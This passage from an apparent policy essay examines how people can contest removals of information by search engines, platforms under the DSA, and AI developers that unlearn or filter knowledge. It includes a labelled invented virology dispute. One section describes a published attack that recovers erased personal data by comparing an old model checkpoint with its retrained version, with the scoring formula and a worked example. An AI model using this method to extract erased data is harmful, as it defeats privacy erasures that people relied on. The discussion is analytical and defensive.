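The person the information describes has the strongest legal position, but mostly for having it removed. Sweden's data-protection authority, IMY, explains in *Rätten till borttagande av sökträffar avseende publiceringar i nyhetsmedier* (2022) that people can complain to it if a search engine refuses to remove results about them. Someone harmed by a removal has a weaker legal position. A scholar whose name a chatbot will not write, as happened to Jonathan Zittrain with ChatGPT, may lose readers even if he never asked for the block.

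Writers whose work is removed are hard to reach. A social network can notify a user whose post it deletes because the user has an account, but an AI developer usually took the text from the web and has no address for whoever wrote it. A novelist could find out that a filter had dropped her books only through a public notice.

Researchers and other users have an interest in contesting a removal because they lose a source they relied on. The historians who stopped the FBI from destroying its files had the same kind of interest. Europe's rules for online platforms let people contest the removal of their own posts, or a refusal to remove a post they reported, but don't help a reader who loses access to somebody else's post.

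Removals can do a community great harm even when no single member loses much. The word list used to filter the C4 dataset removed a disproportionate number of pages mentioning sexual minorities, but few of the people affected would have filed a complaint over one page. An organisation should therefore be able to object on their behalf, as the American Civil Liberties Union did over the detention records.

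A regulator can contest a removal without having lost anything from it. It can read sealed entries and investigate removals that nobody else knows about, but it has limited staff and its own priorities.

Letting everyone object to any removal could be workable, because many objections may make the same point. Most of the 25,000 comments on the detention records, for example, supported a single petition, so one good answer would have dealt with them. A reasonable rule for public knowledge would let anyone object who can name something the model no longer gets right and explain why it matters. That rule would not work for private facts, as search engine operators have found.

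### Search engines that judge their own removals

Since the 2014 *Google Spain* ruling, people in Europe have been able to ask Google to remove certain results from searches for their names. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* says the company must remove links that are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant". *Five years of the right to be forgotten* notes that Google itself has to weigh the person's privacy against the public's access to lawful information. *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten* reports that by May 2019 about 502,000 requesters had asked Google to delist about 3.2 million web addresses, and that Google found 45% of the addresses eligible for removal.

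Google's published reasons are brief. *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten?*, a summary of early figures by the law firm Manatt, attributes 24.7% of refusals to insufficient information and 23.2% to a name that didn't appear on the page. So in nearly half of the refusals, Google apparently didn't consider whether privacy outweighed the public interest. Eighty academics wrote an open letter asking for more data on what search engines were removing.

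Experienced requesters succeed more often than others. Search Engine Land, a trade news site, reports that the 1,000 most frequent requesters accounted for 14.6% of requests but 20.8% of removals, a success rate about 1.4 times the average. Most were law firms and reputation-management agencies. They may have chosen stronger cases, but people without professional help may also have presented theirs poorly.

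The publisher of the page is the opposing party in the dispute. In 2020, Sweden fined Google 75 million kronor, about €7 million, partly for revealing the identities of people who requested removals to website owners. IMY's *Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection imposes administrative fine on Google* (2020) gives two reasons for ending this practice. A website owner could republish the page at a new address, where Google would find it again, and people might not dare to request a removal if they knew the owner would be told.

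Swedish courts later reduced the fine but upheld the objection to the notices. IAPP's *Swedish court rejects Google's appeal in RTBF case* reports the first court's reasoning that Google must weigh the competing interests before it removes a result and, once it has decided for the individual, may not undermine the removal. The court thought the effect on free expression was marginal because the page disappears only from searches on that person's name.

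This reasoning protects the requester well, but it leaves nobody to argue for the publisher or its readers. Google decides alone, and a newspaper may never learn of the removal. The court's point about marginal effects is also weaker for a language model. If a developer removes knowledge of a bankruptcy from the weights, the model may be unable to use it in any answer, including one about bankruptcies in the town that year.

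### Billions of statements of reasons

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that takes down a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons that explains how to challenge the decision. It also submits a version without personal data to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary because platforms had previously published only totals covering six months or more.

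The database listed over 4.7 billion statements in November 2026, but many of them explain little. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that a record must answer before a reader can explain a decision, know its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The database's form allows full answers to four of them: who decided, on what material, under which rule and with what result. It allows partial answers to two, and has no field for why the case was doubtful, what the decision depends on, whether anyone could repeat it, or where to object.

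Brandes also examined 25 real statements, each from a different platform. In 18 of them, the platform never explained why the item broke the rule, although the form has a field for that explanation. A stricter reading raises the count to 24. One platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the counts are rough, but the database clearly omits how to object. Users get that information in their own statement, while an outsider who reads the database does not.

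Another weakness is that the categories overlap. The European Commission found that 99% of decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms instead of the law. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) point out in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that anything a platform bans also violates its terms. A platform that removes an advertisement for a dangerous toy can truthfully choose either "unsafe products" or the catch-all "other violation", and the form includes no rule for choosing between them. An AI developer could likewise file almost any removal under "safety" unless the categories in its log were defined more narrowly.

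Many decisions also seem to be missing from the database. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the totals eight platforms published for the same period. Facebook's figures for actions it took on its own initiative under its terms matched fairly well, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions against users' content, but the database had only 0.17 million. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days and then filed its statements with a median delay of 31 days. Platforms may have counted differently, so the gaps don't prove concealment. Without the second set of figures, nobody would have seen the gaps, and a decision missing from both sets would still go unnoticed.

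### What happens when users appeal

Users who appeal content moderation decisions often win. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through internal complaints. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) cautions that these bodies handle few cases and that the people who appeal are self-selected. The percentages therefore don't show how often platforms are wrong overall.

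A reviewer needs to see the removed material to judge whether the removal was right. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform didn't supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default without judging the merits. Where the centre could review a removed post, it overturned the platform's decision 52% of the time. It also received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts but could properly review fewer than 150.

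Winning may also change nothing, because the decisions aren't binding. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body that employs some of them. The final handling of the content matched the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta's platforms. It helped that User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform before ruling. In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform then corrected its decision without waiting for a ruling.

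### An archive of who asked

Lumen is a research archive of requests to take material off the internet, most of them about copyright. It is valuable because it often shows who made the request, which the EU's database doesn't. Bellingcat's *Lumen* puts the archive's size in mid-2025 at about 43 million notices covering almost 10 billion web addresses.

Researchers have used the archive to find doubtful requests that no single recipient would have collected. Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid* describes a study that examined more than 108 million requests and found clear questions about the validity of 28.4% of them. In 4.2% of cases, the website didn't contain the material identified in the notice. A critic on a University of Akron blog replied that these notices were much less questionable than the study suggested.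 Copyright Evidence's *Ibosiola et al. (2019b)* describes an example that is harder to defend, in which a sender reported over 17 million addresses on a website with only 2 million pages.

Automation has since made careful review of each request nearly impossible. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, Google Search processed more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, many of them for pages it had never indexed.

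An entry in Lumen records a request, which may not have led to a removal. Lumen explains that only some companies report what they did with a request, and that Google sends copies of requests whether or not it complies. The archive can't restore anything, so an objector has to go back to the company. US copyright law gives some objectors a strong remedy. If a hosting company takes down a user's material, the user can send a counter-notice. To keep its legal protection, the company must then generally restore the material within 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

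Publishing requests has limits too. Spain's data-protection agency fined Google €10 million in 2022, partly for sending people's erasure requests to Lumen with their names, email addresses and reasons (AEPD, 2022). The agency said this frustrated the purpose of the right to erasure, and it ordered Google to urge Lumen to delete the data. Both fines protected private individuals, so they don't justify an AI developer hiding the name of a company that requests a removal.

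### What a successful objector could get

Correcting the record is the easiest remedy. If a developer logged knowledge as removed from the weights when it had only blocked the output, a historian might want only an accurate entry. The developer should add the correction as a new entry that refers to the old one, since overwriting would hide the mistake and break any hash chain linking the entries.

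People who will never read a log can still learn about a removal from a notice. Anthropic's apps already show a notice when a filter on Fable triggers. But a developer that deletes knowledge from a model's weights can't rely on the model to flag what is missing, so it would need a separate classifier to detect questions on the subject and add a warning to the answers.

How hard it is to restore the knowledge depends on how the developer removed it. The developer can switch off an output filter in minutes. It can put back a removable module, as in GRAM, if it kept a copy and the rest of the model hasn't changed too much. If the developer used unlearning to alter the weights, it can reload the earlier checkpoint, but that also undoes every improvement made since. It could instead record the changes that unlearning made and subtract them later. Suppose unlearning moved a weight from 0.31 to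 0.33 and a later update moved it to 0.36. Subtracting 0.02 gives 0.34, a value the weight never had. Because the later update was made to a model without the knowledge, the developer would have to test whether the combination works.

If a developer filtered knowledge out of the training data, the model never learned it, so there is nothing to restore. The developer would have to train the model on the missing texts, and could do so only if it had kept them or a list of where to find them. Full retraining for one objector would rarely be proportionate. More realistic remedies are further training on a small set of texts or a binding promise to include them in the next full training run.

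### Why a kept checkpoint can defeat an erasure

A developer that keeps the old checkpoint in case someone objects to the removal also keeps everything it agreed to erase. *Breaking the Gold Standard* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more someone can extract using both the old model and its retrained version than using the old model alone. The attack exaggerates the difference between the versions, as in model diffing, but favours the words that the removal suppressed. At one setting, it scores each possible next word as $p_{\text{old}}^2/p_{\text{new}}$, where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the word's probabilities under the old and retrained models.

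Suppose a deleted medical record listed diabetes. Asked to complete the record, the old model gives "asthma" a probability of 0.4 and "diabetes" 0.2, so it would answer wrongly on its own. The new model gives them 0.5 and 0.05. The scores are 0.32 for asthma and 0.8 for diabetes, and the attacker learns the right diagnosis from the size of the drop.

Wu and colleagues gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage and counted how often it reproduced the second half exactly. On one benchmark, the rate for a small model called Phi-1.5 was 0.4% using the retrained version alone, 10.1% using the old version alone, and 22.4% using both. For a larger Llama 2 model, the rates were 1.3%, 38.4% and 43.8%, so most of the danger there came from the old version alone. The researchers had fine-tuned both models on the texts, and an attacker who didn't know how a passage began would probably recover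 less.

Keeping the old checkpoint also raises a legal problem. If it can still reveal a person's details, then by the European regulators' reasoning it probably still contains personal data, and the developer needs a lawful ground for keeping it. The possibility that somebody might object to the removal is a much better ground for keeping knowledge of virology than for keeping details of one man's debts.

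### An invented dispute over virology

This example is entirely invented and continues the case of the developer that deleted a virology module from checkpoint 41 of its public model in March 2026. The full record behind the log entry for that deletion follows the ten questions Brandes proposed.

| Question | Answer in the record |
|---|---|
| What did someone propose? | The biosecurity team proposed removing methods for enhancing pathogens (class B-2) |
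| Why was the answer not obvious? | Public-health work uses some of the same knowledge; one board member preferred an output filter |
| What material did the board consider? | Test scores and two outside reviews, with details sealed |
| Who decided? | The safety board, by four votes to one |
| Under what rule, and how did it apply? | "Remove knowledge that gives substantial help in making a pathogen more dangerous." The reviewers found that the model gave such help |
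| What changed, and for how long? | The public model lost the module; next review March 2027 |
| What does the record not establish? | That all hazardous knowledge is gone, or that other virology is unharmed |
| What does the decision depend on? | The module being the main source of the hazardous knowledge |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | An auditor can repeat the tests on both checkpoints, but not the board's judgement |
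| Where can people object? | An outside panel accepts objections from anyone with a specific example |

The public log entry shows that the virology score fell to 34%, while the general biology score fell by only four points. When someone asks about virology, the app adds a notice: "We have reduced this model's knowledge of some virology. See removal B-2."

Dr. Osei, a public-health researcher, follows the link. Her team uses the model to help read reports of bird flu on farms, and it has begun to miss mutations that published guidance lists as warning signs. She objects on April 10 and attaches 40 questions, with the model's answers that she saved in February and new ones from April. The model got 33 right in February and 14 in April. She asks the developer to restore the whole module.

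The developer has two weeks to reverse its decision and declines to do so. The case goes to a panel of three people from outside the company, who may read the sealed material. Because Osei chose her own questions, the panel writes 200 more from the published guidance and tests both checkpoints on them. The old one answers 82% correctly and the new one 47%. The panel finds nothing wrong with the board's reason for the removal, but the board never tested the model on disease surveillance, and the small drop in general biology did not reflect the large loss there.

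The panel then asks whether the developer can repair this without bringing the danger back. The developer trains a copy of the new model on the published surveillance guidance. The copy scores 74% on the panel's questions and 35% on the virology test, almost the same as before the extra training. On June 12 the panel rules partly for Osei:

- The developer adds the surveillance results to the log as a correction.
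- The notice warns users not to rely on the model for reading surveillance reports until the repair is complete.
- Osei's team gets supervised access to checkpoint 41 within two weeks.
- The developer releases the repaired version within 60 days, after outsiders have repeated both tests.
- The module stays out of the public model.

The developer must also publish what it did about each point, so that everyone can see if it ignores the ruling.

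If the developer had deleted checkpoint 41, the panel could still compare Osei's saved answers, but it could not test the old model on new questions or give her access to it. Appeals Centre Europe decides for the user when a platform withholds the evidence. That is reasonable for a removed holiday photograph, but hazardous virology knowledge should not be restored by default. The panel could instead order the correction, the notice and the extra training, and record that the developer had made a full review impossible.

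### The same procedure with a private person's data

Suppose instead that the developer has removed the model's knowledge of the accountant Marsh's bankruptcy, at his request. The public log shows only a range for the whole class of such removals. The app adds no notice, because every reader who saw a warning beside his name would conclude that he had something to hide. For the reasons the Swedish authority gave, the developer also does not write to the newspapers that reported the bankruptcy.

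The developer also treats the old checkpoint differently, keeping an encrypted copy for 30 days in case the removal has damaged other answers and then destroying it. Nobody outside the company gets access during that time. The public loses little, because the newspaper reports survive and the developer can train a later model on them if it has to.

The hardest problem is finding anyone to object, because Marsh is content with the removal and nobody else knows about it. The developer has an independent reviewer read a sample of the sealed entries each quarter and argue the public's side. The reviewer looks for removals that never qualified, such as one where a company director was presented as a private individual.

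Two years later Marsh runs for county treasurer. A local journalist can't object to a removal she has never heard of, but she can ask the developer to recheck its sealed entries against the list of candidates. The developer agrees but tells her nothing about any individual. The reviewer finds Marsh's entry and invites him to respond. He argues that the bankruptcy is nearly 20 years old. The reviewer decides that voters choosing someone to manage public money have a legitimate interest in the bankruptcy, and gives Marsh time to complain to the data-protection regulator before anything changes.

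If the decision stands, the developer stops blocking answers about the bankruptcy and filtering the newspaper reports out of its training data. The chatbot can then find the reports through a web search, and the next model may learn about them in training. The journalist still gets no letter confirming that she was right, but she can check by asking the chatbot about the bankruptcy.
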